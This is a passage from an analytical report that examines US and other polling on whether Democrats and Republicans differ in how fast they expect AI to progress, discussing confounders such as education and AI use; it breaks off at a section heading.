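| **Sees or expects fast progress** | Bernie Sanders, senator: wrote of "the speed at which it is progressing" (by February 2026)<br>Alex Bores, Democratic state legislator: AI moved "very, very quickly from the theoretical to the real" (February 2026)<br>Bracy, who writes as one of "us Progressives": AI systems "are only getting more powerful" (2026) | Steve Bannon, former White House chief strategist: AI will wipe out entry-level office jobs (May 2025) |
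| **Doubts it** | Tyler Austin Harper, journalist and self-described leftist: language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything (summer 2025)<br>Gita Jackson, self-described "hard leftist": the models can't reason (February 2026) | David Sacks, White House AI and crypto czar: the predicted rapid take-off has not happened (August 2025) |

Every cell includes someone, but few of the entries are proper forecasts. Sanders and Bores describe progress so far. Harper and Jackson deny that AI understands or reasons, but as the chess program shows, lacking those abilities needn't limit what it can do. Bannon was talking about jobs and gave no date. Sacks rejected a sudden leap but didn't rule out steady improvement.

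This section does not count several obvious examples as evidence. Bender and Doctorow both doubt AI, but Kagan-Kans is the one who associates them with the left, and his own classification should not be used to support his argument. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", but this line concerns AI's effects, not how fast it will progress. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, tested the line on American voters, and 44% agreed with it. The political writer Kyle Saunders describes Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 as openly accelerationist, which indicates the pace Vance prefers rather than the pace he expects.

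Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, sorts American political elites into four groups, by party and by whether they are for or against AI. He places Sanders and Bannon against AI and Sacks for it. On the pace of progress, Sanders and Bannon talk as if AI is moving fast, while Sacks played down the fastest forecasts. Opponents of AI have a good reason to stress its speed, because there would be little need to stop a slow technology, and officials who want light regulation have an equally good reason to say that nothing dramatic is about to happen.

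The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence also doesn't show whether the left or the right expects faster progress. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. Its signers included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who worked in the White House under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Their signatures show that concern about superintelligence crosses party lines, but not when any of the three expects it, because someone who thought it was fifty years away could sign as sincerely as someone who thought it was three years away. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in 2026, but the bill doesn't show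 when they expect superintelligence either.

Even with perfect forecasts in every cell, a list of public figures could not tell us whether politics and expected pace go together. For two yes-or-no traits, the correlation is

r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a and b are the numbers on the left who expect fast progress and who doubt it, and c and d are the same numbers for the right. The table has a = 3, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 1, which gives r ≈ 0.09, with the left slightly *more* inclined to expect fast progress. Adding Bender and Doctorow as left-wing doubters makes b = 4, and the result becomes r ≈ −0.06, with the left slightly less inclined. Two decisions about whom to include have reversed the finding. A longer list would have the same fault, since writers choose public figures because they are famous or because they illustrate a point. The two left-wing doubters in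 the table are also journalists, while both entries on the right have worked in the White House, so any difference between them could come from their jobs. Only a sample chosen without regard to people's opinions can avoid these problems.

### What voters think of AI's thinking

A YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults in July 2026 comes close to testing Kagan-Kans's first premise on ordinary people. YouGov asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. A third said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. YouGov's article doesn't break down these answers by party, but it does compare the parties on a related question about how AI's thinking compares with that of well-known people.

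Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI thinks better than each public figure on YouGov's list, except Trump, Vance and Elon Musk. Many of these answers reflect opinions of the politician more than opinions of AI. Just over half of Americans said that AI thinks better than Trump, and nearly as many said it thinks better than Biden. Ken Jennings, the quiz champion, is a fairer test of opinions about AI because few people have partisan feelings about him, and Republicans were also more likely to rate AI above him. This fits the claim that the left has a lower opinion of present AI, although YouGov's article doesn't give the size of the gap.

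Experience with AI may explain some of the difference. Frequent users were more likely than people who rarely or never use AI to say that it beats humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creative tasks. YouGov also reports that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to use AI, though other surveys find that Democrats use it more at work.

None of these questions is about the future, but YouGov asked about it in an August 2025 poll. Harris voters rated present AI lower than Trump voters did but seemed to expect about as much improvement over the next decade. Kagan-Kans's argument depends on doubts about present AI leading people to expect less progress, and the poll gives no sign that they do.

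## The view that AI is becoming a party issue

Democratic voters increasingly share the hostility of some left-wing writers to AI, which makes that hostility matter more. Republicans were the more worried party in 2023, but by autumn 2026 Democrats were much more worried. Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, warns that AI may become politicised as climate science did. Supporters of the two parties now feel differently about AI and disagree about how firmly the government should control it. It is much less clear that they expect it to progress at different speeds.

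### How far apart the parties are

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited, a question about AI's expected effect. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Among Republicans, that share fell nine points after 2023, to 50%. It had been about 13 points higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2023, but by 2025 the parties were level.

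A University of Massachusetts poll in April 2025 also found the parties close. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, the political scientists who ran it, report that 29% of each party expected AI to make them more productive. Support for strict regulation was 12 percentage points higher among Democrats, but Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" on it because majorities of both supported it and party had no significant effect once they controlled for other factors. Those factors included ideology, which overlaps heavily with party, so the result doesn't show that political views made no difference.

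Polls from 2026 mostly find wider gaps. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and Axios published its annual company reputation poll with the Harris Poll in May. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Two more polls followed in October. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults, and The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covered 1,000 likely Georgia voters. The table shows what each result measures.

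| Poll | What it measures | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Expected effect | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Same poll | Policy | Government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Expected effect | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
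| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Expected effect | AI will affect the US negatively over ten years | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| Axios and Harris, May 2026 | Change in opinion of AI | More positive than a year ago | 35% | 44% | −9 |
| Same poll | Expected effect | AI will harm their career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Preferred pace | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
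| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | Expected effect | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| Same poll | Policy | Government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 (Georgia) | Policy | Government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Same poll | Policy | Oppose more data centres for AI | 79% | 47% | 32 |

The gaps between the parties seem to grow down the table, but the pollsters asked different questions. When YouGov asked in 2026 whether AI is advancing too quickly, the parties were only 5 points apart, compared with 22 points in AP-NORC's poll. Answers to some questions also depend on what people think of the government. Democrats may say that it does too little about AI partly because Donald Trump runs it.

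Changes within one pollster's series are more reliable evidence. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 found that 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals. Given a choice between careful development and rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten voters chose careful development, including majorities in every group. Republicans and conservatives were more likely than Democrats and liberals to choose rapid advances.

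Majorities of both parties want more AI regulation in every poll in the table that asked about it, which is a reason to doubt that AI is a party issue in the way gun control is. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. But majorities of the two parties do take opposite sides on some questions. The Pulse of NH reports that in the October ABC poll, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society and 57% called it good for them personally, while most Democrats called it bad for society and for them personally.

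### Why the parties changed places

Fixed differences in temperament, which people sometimes use to explain political divides over technology, could not by themselves explain a shift from Republicans being more worried about AI to Democrats being more worried. Conservatives might distrust AI because they value tradition, or welcome it because they trust business, but either disposition, if it stayed fixed, would keep the same party more worried year after year.

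Jones's survey gives the most detailed evidence of when the change happened. Every day since 18 April 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", then answer a few questions about themselves, including which party they belong to or lean towards. The statement is closer to a measure of the pace people want than the pace they expect, although it doesn't mention speed. Jones scores the seven possible answers from -3 to +3. By 31 May 2026 he had answers from 8,551 people.

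From December 2024 onwards, average support was higher among Republicans than Democrats. Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress the month before. Jones suggests that partisans may support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power. He also guesses that Republicans may have liked AI's growing commercial use and that Democrats may have disliked its association with Elon Musk.

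The parties could have crossed some months before or after the election, because each month's sample is small. Eleven people a day makes about 330 a month. If 130 of those belong to each party, the monthly party gap has a margin of error of about 0.4 points on Jones's scale, using the spread of answers implied by his comparison of men and women. That is nearly as large as the fall in average support across the whole sample between the first 30 days and the last 30, which was about 0.5 points. Prolific's users are also volunteers, and Jones doesn't claim that they represent the country perfectly.

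A change of power can't explain the whole trend. Support in the full sample peaked around April 2025 and then fell by about one point a year, with Republicans in office throughout. If the election had only moved enthusiasm from one party to the other, the average should have stayed roughly level.

The timing of the changes in Pew's figures is a bigger difficulty. Democrats' concern rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, but 15 of those points came by 2023, while Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more likely cause of that early rise. Only the later changes, a 5-point rise among Democrats and a 9-point fall among Republicans, fit the change of president.

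There is better evidence that the party in power affects whom people trust with AI. In a March 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Republicans have traditionally been more suspicious of regulation than Democrats, so they probably trusted American regulators more partly because Republicans were in power. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that 32% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats expected AI to improve government effectiveness over ten years. The parties differed less on how AI would affect the country as a whole.

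Alliances between politicians and companies may also matter. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which sells similar products, had a gap of only 1 point in 2026. Earlier that year, it had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. General attitudes toward AI should affect opinions of both companies, so the difference fits the idea that people notice which side a company is on. But two companies are weak evidence for a general rule, and these two differ in many other ways.

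Fixed values could still have contributed if people came to associate AI with different things. Jones invites people to explain their answers, and the odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity grew by a factor of about 6.5 each year. A Democrat who has always cared about the environment could have welcomed AI in 2021 and opposed it in 2026 because of data centres. Age may also play a part, since support fell faster among younger people in Jones's survey and Axios notes that younger voters lean left.

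The next change of party in the White House would help distinguish between these explanations. Democrats should become friendlier to AI under a Democratic president if people mainly respond to who governs, but not if they mainly object to data centres.

### How easily AI could divide voters

Political scientists were studying whether AI could divide voters before the parties switched positions. In November 2023, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians through YouGov. They asked whether respondents expected AI to complement workers or replace them, and how they thought it would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality. Their paper, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, uses the answers to study who people think will win and lose from the technology.

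The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers. One possible pattern is expecting AI both to replace workers and to lower wages. The patterns don't have to be specified in advance. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) names four groups. "Complementers" see AI as a tool that makes people more capable, "Substituters" expect it to replace them, "Skeptics" doubt that it will have its promised impacts, and "Uncertains" don't know what to think.

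Which of these groups people belonged to predicted their politics. Substituters were more likely to support immigration restrictions, automation taxes and heavy regulation of AI. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, explains that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, while those with a more hopeful view preferred retraining and other policies that help workers adapt. The beliefs also lined up with existing party divisions, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit them.

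The survey doesn't support the word "easily". It found beliefs that a politician might use, but it didn't test how a politician's message affects people. People's party could also shape what they believe about AI and jobs, rather than the other way around.

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, separately analyses a conjoint experiment from the same survey. In this type of experiment, researchers randomly vary several features of a scenario to see which ones change people's answers. Here, companies either adopted generative AI or moved work abroad, with jobs gained or lost and prices raised or lowered. According to Poliscidata's *Voters Favor AI Over Offshoring, But Partisan Divides Are Growing*, respondents cared about prices at least as much as about jobs, and they preferred AI to offshoring. This preference was especially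 strong among American Democrats.

In late 2023, Democrats were relatively friendly to AI, at least when the alternative was sending work abroad. This matches GovAI's 2018 survey, in which Democrats supported developing AI slightly more than Republicans did. But party positions can change quickly, and a politician who relied on the 2023 results and attacked AI to please Republicans would have been appealing to the wrong party within about a year.

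Of the four groups, only the Skeptics are defined by something close to an expected pace of AI progress. Even they could doubt AI's promised impacts for other reasons, such as expecting companies to be slow to use it. A Complementer and a Substituter could expect equally capable machines in the same year and disagree only about what employers will do with them.

### Why "too fast" fits any forecast

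The widest gap on pace in these polls, AP-NORC's 22 points, is about how fast people want AI to develop. A Democrat and a Republican could both expect human-level AI in 2040 and still answer differently. If the Democrat would prefer 2060 and the Republican is content with 2040, the Democrat will say that AI is developing too fast and the Republican that its speed is about right.

The Democrat and the Republican could give the pollster the same two answers as before with different forecasts. They would do so if the Democrat expected human-level AI in 2030 and the Republican in 2040, and both preferred 2040. They would also do so if the Democrat expected it in 2070 and wanted it never to arrive, while the Republican expected it in 2035 and was eager for it. The party gap in "too fast" answers is therefore compatible with Democrats expecting faster progress than Republicans do, slower progress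 or the same.

Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from New Mexico who responded to the poll, told the Associated Press that once AI gets going, "it progresses fast on its own". She expects that to continue and isn't bothered by the speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A pollster who recorded only that she didn't answer "too fast" would miss that she expects fast progress.

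A question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring how fast people expect AI to progress. A slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. But the question compares the present with what people remember expecting, so it doesn't measure what they expect next. Someone who had expected no progress and someone who had expected a great deal could both have given the same answer.

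### How feelings could become forecasts

For AI to become a party issue in the sense relevant to this report, partisans' feelings about AI would have to influence how fast they expect it to progress. This could happen in a few ways.

People often take cues from party leaders on subjects they know little about. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the Democrats in the United States and of the Greens in Germany were more likely than other parties' supporters to want AI systems moderated, for example to make them safer or less biased. The paper attributes this to signals from party elites, since the parties' leaders differ in the same way. But its data come from a single point in time, and voters may instead have chosen a party whose views they already shared.

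Republicans only partly follow Trump on AI policy. He opposes slowing AI down, but 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that it is developing too fast. Trump voters in Republican states also favour candidates who would regulate AI companies, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism*, although the institute campaigns against AI acceleration. Trump's closest supporters follow him more. In the October ABC poll, 53% of "MAGA" Republicans supported building data centres, compared with 30% of all adults.

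Voters who wanted to adopt Trump's forecast of AI progress would struggle to find one. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which might suggest that very powerful systems are far off, but he also talks of a race with China, which suggests that they are close enough to be worth racing for. Leaders can tell their supporters clearly what to think about regulation without telling them what to expect from AI by 2035.

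Motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence more harshly when it supports an unwelcome conclusion, could change forecasts without any instruction from a leader. A Democrat who dislikes OpenAI might look for flaws in an impressive test result but accept a story about a chatbot's mistakes without checking it. The American experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested for a similar bias in elections. Some people read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively, and others read about Republican candidates doing so. If partisans protect their own side, they should react less to the story about their own party. A similar experiment on the pace of AI would show people the same evidence of progress, attributed to a company their party either likes or dislikes.

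Some people may also give survey answers they don't believe to show loyalty to their party. A Republican might say that AI will soon cure most diseases to show support for Trump's technology policy, but plan for retirement as if nothing would change. Pollsters can test for this by paying respondents for accurate forecasts. If the party gap shrinks when respondents are paid, part of it was probably an expression of loyalty. Long-range AI forecasts are hard to reward because nobody knows the answer for years, but questions about the next six or twelve months would work.

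None of these mechanisms determines which party would expect faster progress. Someone who dislikes AI may dismiss it as hype and expect little, or fear it and expect a great deal soon. Republicans who like AI could expect faster progress because they want it, or slower progress because they think the people predicting upheaval are exaggerating. If the two reactions are equally common within a party, its average forecast won't change, even if politics has affected nearly every member's forecast.

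In the October ABC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction from AI (40% to 24%) and of greater economic inequality (66% to 36%). They were less likely to see a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier (29% to 42%) or creating many new jobs (9% to 17%). If Democrats had just expected more powerful AI, they might have given higher figures for benefits as well as harms. The answers instead seem to follow people's general opinion of AI. They may be sincere, but they don't show that the parties disagree about how fast AI will progress.

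The best evidence that beliefs are starting to divide by party comes from *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which uses a Gallup panel of American workers. Through 2025, the parties didn't differ measurably in how much they thought AI threatened to displace them from their jobs. By the first quarter of 2026, there was a gap of 4.2 percentage points. People who expect AI to take their jobs must think it will be able to do the work, or that their employers will believe it can. Their expectation is therefore closer to a forecast of AI progress than an opinion about whether AI is good would be, but it is still about an effect of AI rather than how fast AI will progress. The gap is also small and recent.

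In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute found almost no gap between the parties on whether advanced AI will come at all, which counts against this view. By then, Republicans in Jones's survey had been keener on AI development than Democrats for most of a year. If people's forecasts do follow their feelings about AI, they hadn't visibly done so by then.

### Testing the link

An experiment with party cues would be the most direct test of this view. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes one that the political scientist Kevin Mullinix published in 2016 on taxes and another policy. Some participants saw no party endorsement, some saw each party take its usual position, and others saw the positions reversed. For AI, researchers could tell one group that Republican leaders expect human-level systems by 2035 and Democratic leaders don't, tell another the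 opposite, and tell a third nothing. Everyone would then give their own probability or date. Because participants would be assigned to groups at random, a difference between the groups would be due to the cue.

Such an experiment needs a fairly large sample. Suppose half of Republicans would, without a cue, expect human-level AI by 2035. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cue that moves that share by 5 points, researchers would need about 1,600 Republicans in each group. With three groups for each of the two parties, the total is nearly 10,000 people. A study of 1,000 people could reliably detect only a much larger effect, so finding no effect would not rule out a modest one.

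An experiment can show that cues can change forecasts, but testing whether they do so in real politics requires following people over time. Magistro now has funding for part of this work. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes four YouGov surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months. They will ask whether people think AI replaces workers, raises prices or cuts wages. Adding a question about dates would make the surveys much more useful for studying expected pace, especially if the same people answered every time. Researchers could then see whether someone who turned against AI in one survey had changed their forecast by the next, or whether the forecast had changed first. A single poll can't distinguish between the two, because the correlation between party and forecast would look the same.

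Jones's daily survey could provide a cheaper test. It costs a few dollars a day, takes two minutes to complete and will run until at least June 2027. If it included a question about when people expect human-level AI and continued through the 2028 presidential election, it would record Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts before and after the vote. AI's actual rate of progress is unlikely to change on election night, so if the two groups' forecasts moved in opposite directions in the following weeks, politics would be the obvious explanation.

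## The view that other differences matter more

In the Gallup panel of American workers that Bloom and Makridis analysed, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. The Democrats were also about four years younger on average, and a smaller share of them were men. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the parties' forecasts, even if politics had no effect.

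Some of the American evidence fits this view. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, views on whether advanced AI will come differed far more by income and knowledge of AI than by party. Hatz and colleagues found that local officials' expectations about AI's effects up to 2050 varied mainly by education and gender, and less by age and party. Better-educated officials were more likely to expect AI to improve transport and also more worried about surveillance. They may have expected AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, but they were less worried than others that it would make a war between great powers more likely.

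### Who uses AI at work

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Bloom and Makridis tried to find out how much of the party gap in AI use other traits can explain. They did not study forecasts about AI. Gallup asked 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65 how often they used AI in their jobs, in four rounds between spring 2024 and the end of 2025, and most people answered in at least two rounds. Democrats were ahead in every round. The share using AI daily or a few times a week rose from 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans in the first round to 27.8% and 22.5% in the last quarter of 2025.

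The sample left out people who had only ever called themselves independents. Other independents were counted under the party they had last named. When Bloom and Makridis treated independents as a separate group, independents' use of AI fell between the levels for the two parties.

They then estimated how much more likely Democrats were than Republicans to be frequent users, holding different traits constant each time. The table shows their results for all four rounds combined.

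| Held constant, besides the date of the survey | Democrats' lead in frequent use, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4.8 |
| Age, sex, race, children and marriage | 4.1 |
| Education | 0.8 |
| Broad occupation | 1.6 |
| Industry | 2.3 |
| All of these | −2.1 |

Education alone accounts for most of the gap. In the published figures, graduates were 16.2 points more likely to be frequent users than people who had never been to college. The share of graduates was 27 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and 27% of 16.2 is about 4.4 points. Republicans had slightly more people with some college education but no degree, who used AI a little more than those with none, which reduces that by about 0.4 points. Education therefore accounts for about 4 of the 4.8 points, and the remaining 0.8 in the table could easily be chance.

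More surprisingly, the last row shows that among people with similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation and industry, Democrats were slightly *less* likely to use AI often. This would fit Republicans' greater enthusiasm for AI by 2025, but a 2-point difference after so many adjustments is weak evidence about attitudes. Bloom and Makridis report the same pattern in a later version with data from early 2026. Brookings, which estimated AI exposure by county, also attributes the political pattern on its map to people's jobs and skills.

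Frequent AI use varies much more by a worker's rank than by their party. Makridis (2026) used the same panel in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* and found that just over 40% of senior leaders were frequent users by early 2026, compared with just over 20% of employees who manage nobody. That gap is about four times the gap between the parties.

The case for other differences is weaker on the panel's one question about the future. Workers rated how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. In the 2025 data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But according to Bloom and Makridis, the gap of about 4 points that appeared in early 2026 is the one party difference that education and jobs do not explain, so party may be starting to matter in its own right on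 this question.

### An invented example

Using AI could affect how fast a person expects it to progress. Someone who has watched a chatbot go from failing at spreadsheets to building them well may expect it to keep improving. The invented figures below show how this could produce a party gap. They describe two parties of 1,000 people each and give the number in each group who expect human-level AI by 2035.

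| Invented figures | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, expect human-level AI by 2035 | 360 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Everyone else | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, expect human-level AI by 2035 | 120 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| Whole party | 480 (48%) | 390 (39%) |

A poll could show a 9-point gap between Party A and Party B in expectations about AI progress solely because Party A has twice as many frequent AI users. In this example, frequent users give the same answers in both parties, and people who rarely use AI also answer alike whichever party they support.

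The real difference in use is much smaller than the invented one. At the end of 2025, the parties were 5.3 points apart in frequent use at work. If frequent users were 30 points more likely than others to expect human-level AI by 2035, the resulting party gap in that forecast would be only 1.6 points (5.3% of 30). Even if every frequent user expected it and nobody else did, the gap would be 5.3 points. Differences in AI use at work therefore can't explain a large party gap in forecasts, if one exists. It is also uncertain which party uses AI more, because YouGov found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it in general.

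### When controls remove too much

Politics could also have caused the whole 9-point gap in the same invented table. Suppose Party B's leaders have spent two years telling supporters that chatbots are biased against them, and many supporters stopped using AI as a result. Those supporters now see less of what AI can do, so they expect slower progress. Comparing users with users still makes the gap disappear, because politics affected the forecasts by changing who uses AI.

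In Bloom and Makridis's data, differences in education and jobs explained the party gap in AI use, so there is little sign that Republicans were avoiding AI at work for political reasons. Bloom and Makridis do suggest that people's politics might affect their trust in AI, what they hear about it and the workplaces they join. They also point to earlier surveys in which Americans of both parties thought popular AI systems leaned left.

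Education is safer to hold constant than use of AI, since most people finish their education long before they form an opinion about chatbots. But politics and college attendance may still influence each other. Occupation is riskier than education, because people may choose public-sector or technology jobs partly for political reasons. Use of AI is the riskiest, because people who already expect rapid progress may take up AI for that reason. An analyst who controls for use may then be controlling for a result of the expectation being studied.

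Whether to control for other differences depends on the question. The raw gap between parties is the right figure for predicting a person's forecast from their party, whatever causes the gap. Finding out whether politics changes forecasts would require an experiment. Researchers could give a random half of a sample free access to a good AI system for a year, and ask everyone for forecasts before and after. If access made no difference, AI use can't be what links party to forecast. If it did, researchers would know how large an effect to allow for, and could separately study whether politics determines who uses AI without being given it.

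### Two political lines instead of one

Perhaps politics matters, but pollsters have been measuring the wrong part of it. A left-right scale places a civil libertarian who distrusts the police close to a trade unionist who wants more police if the two agree about taxes. Sippy and colleagues avoided this problem in their British study by also using a libertarian-authoritarian scale.

The largest differences were over uses of AI that involve the state's power over individuals. On the study's score of benefit minus concern, the right was 0.8 points more favourable than the left to using AI to assess welfare claims, and authoritarians were 0.9 points more favourable than libertarians to facial recognition in policing. For large language models, the technology behind most current forecasts of rapid progress, the left-right gap was only 0.1 points and the libertarian-authoritarian gap only 0.2.

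The study also covered specific worries, of which worries about accuracy come closest to a judgement of what AI can do. The table shows the percentage in each group who were concerned that AI would be inaccurate.

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 63% | 45% | 61% | 47% |
| Assessing welfare claims | 43% | 28% | 39% | 31% |
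| Predicting loan repayment | 30% | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| Mental health chatbots | 51% | 46% | 51% | 46% |
| Driverless cars | 46% | 40% | 39% | 45% |
| Robotic care assistants | 44% | 41% | 39% | 47% |
| Detecting cancer risk | 25% | 23% | 20% | 27% |

The left was more worried than the right about every use, which fits the claim that the left has a lower opinion of present AI. On the libertarian-authoritarian scale, libertarians were more worried about the systems for policing and welfare, and authoritarians about cars, care robots and cancer scans. If these answers reflected a general view of how capable AI is, one group should have been more worried about every use. People seem to have judged each use partly by who would be using it on whom.

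Other traits mattered more than politics for some uses of AI and less for others. With controls included, people with basic digital skills scored robotic care assistants 0.45 points higher than people without those skills, while each point further right on the left-right scale added only 0.09. For welfare claims, each point further right added 0.32, and digital skills made no significant difference.

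Nobody in the study gave a date for anything. Many of its questions mention speed, but they are about whether AI would make a service faster. When 62% of libertarians and 50% of authoritarians named speed and efficiency as a benefit of large language models, they were talking about how quickly the models finish a task, not how quickly they expected AI to progress.

A Canadian study shows another way a single left-right scale can mislead. *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, by Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, used a summer 2023 survey of about 5,400 Toronto residents. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed the use of AI in general, whether they thought its use should be encouraged or restricted, how they had voted in the 2021 federal election, and where they stood on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

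People further to the right were slightly more favourable to AI. After controls that included age, education, income, gender and familiarity with AI, people one standard deviation further to the right were on average 0.04 standard deviations more supportive of AI and 0.08 more supportive of encouraging it. The whole model explained about 8% of the variation in support, and nearly all of that must have come from the controls.

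Comparing parties gives a different picture. Support was 0.09 standard deviations above average among voters for the centre-left Liberals and 0.08 below it among voters for the more left-wing New Democrats. The gap between these two left-of-centre parties was about three times the gap between the New Democrats and the Conservatives, whose voters were close to average. Support was lowest, at 0.48 below average, among voters for the People's Party, the furthest right of the five. If support peaks near the centre and falls on both sides, a straight line fitted from left to right will be almost flat, and an analyst who looked only at that line would conclude that politics hardly matters.

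Mansell and colleagues suggest that populist voters on the left and right may worry more about losing jobs to automation, though they say their data can't confirm it. The People's Party result rests on 76 voters. The respondents were volunteers in one large city, and nearly four in five placed themselves left of the midpoint, so the survey is weak evidence about the Canadian right.

The Toronto survey didn't measure expected pace either. Its closest question was whether people were optimistic about artificial intelligence, which could refer to its speed or its effects. Those on the right reported somewhat more optimism (r was about 0.16 after controls, among 619 people).

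### Other traits and expected dates

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports an early survey that collected both political orientation and forecasts of AI progress. The researchers surveyed 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 for the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral status of AI and animals. They combined the answers into eight indices, including trust in AI, perceived threat and the belief that language models have minds. Political orientation was among the most consistent predictors, along with age, gender, religion and exposure to AI, each of which significantly predicted at least five of the eight indices.

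The survey also asked when more advanced AI would arrive, but the published regressions leave those answers out. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports median answers of two years for AGI and five for both human-level AI and superintelligence, excluding people who said never. The survey deliberately left the terms undefined, and the three-year gap between AGI and human-level AI suggests many people took "AGI" to mean something fairly modest. The answers are now mostly of historical interest, but the data are public, so anyone could check whether political orientation predicted them.

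Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* that left-right orientation did not significantly predict when people expected AI to have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Neither did age, gender, religiosity or use of AI. They surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the median was 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. Others gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

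This result supports the view that politics matters little, but it fits poorly with the view that other differences matter more. People disagreed widely (the standard deviation of their probabilities for 2034 was about 32 points), yet none of the five traits significantly predicted their answers. Education didn't predict dates in the Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues either. Income and knowledge of AI, which divided Americans on whether advanced AI will come at all, may predict dates better, but testing that requires asking people for dates.

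Expecting AI to have subjective experience is also different from expecting it to be capable, since a person could expect AI to outperform every lawyer by 2030 but never to feel anything. The American public tends to link the two, though. Most of Dreksler and colleagues' respondents thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a judge or therapist, or to write a complex book. Their sample gave them about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.1, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect of politics, age or use of AI.

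## Whether experts' politics show in their forecasts

The most careful forecasts of AI progress come from surveys of experts, but the organisations that run the main surveys haven't published the forecasts broken down by the experts' politics. The evidence on whether politics affects these forecasts is therefore indirect. Some of the best comes from studies of other professionals, such as credit analysts and economists, that measured both their politics and their professional judgement.

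### What the expert surveys record

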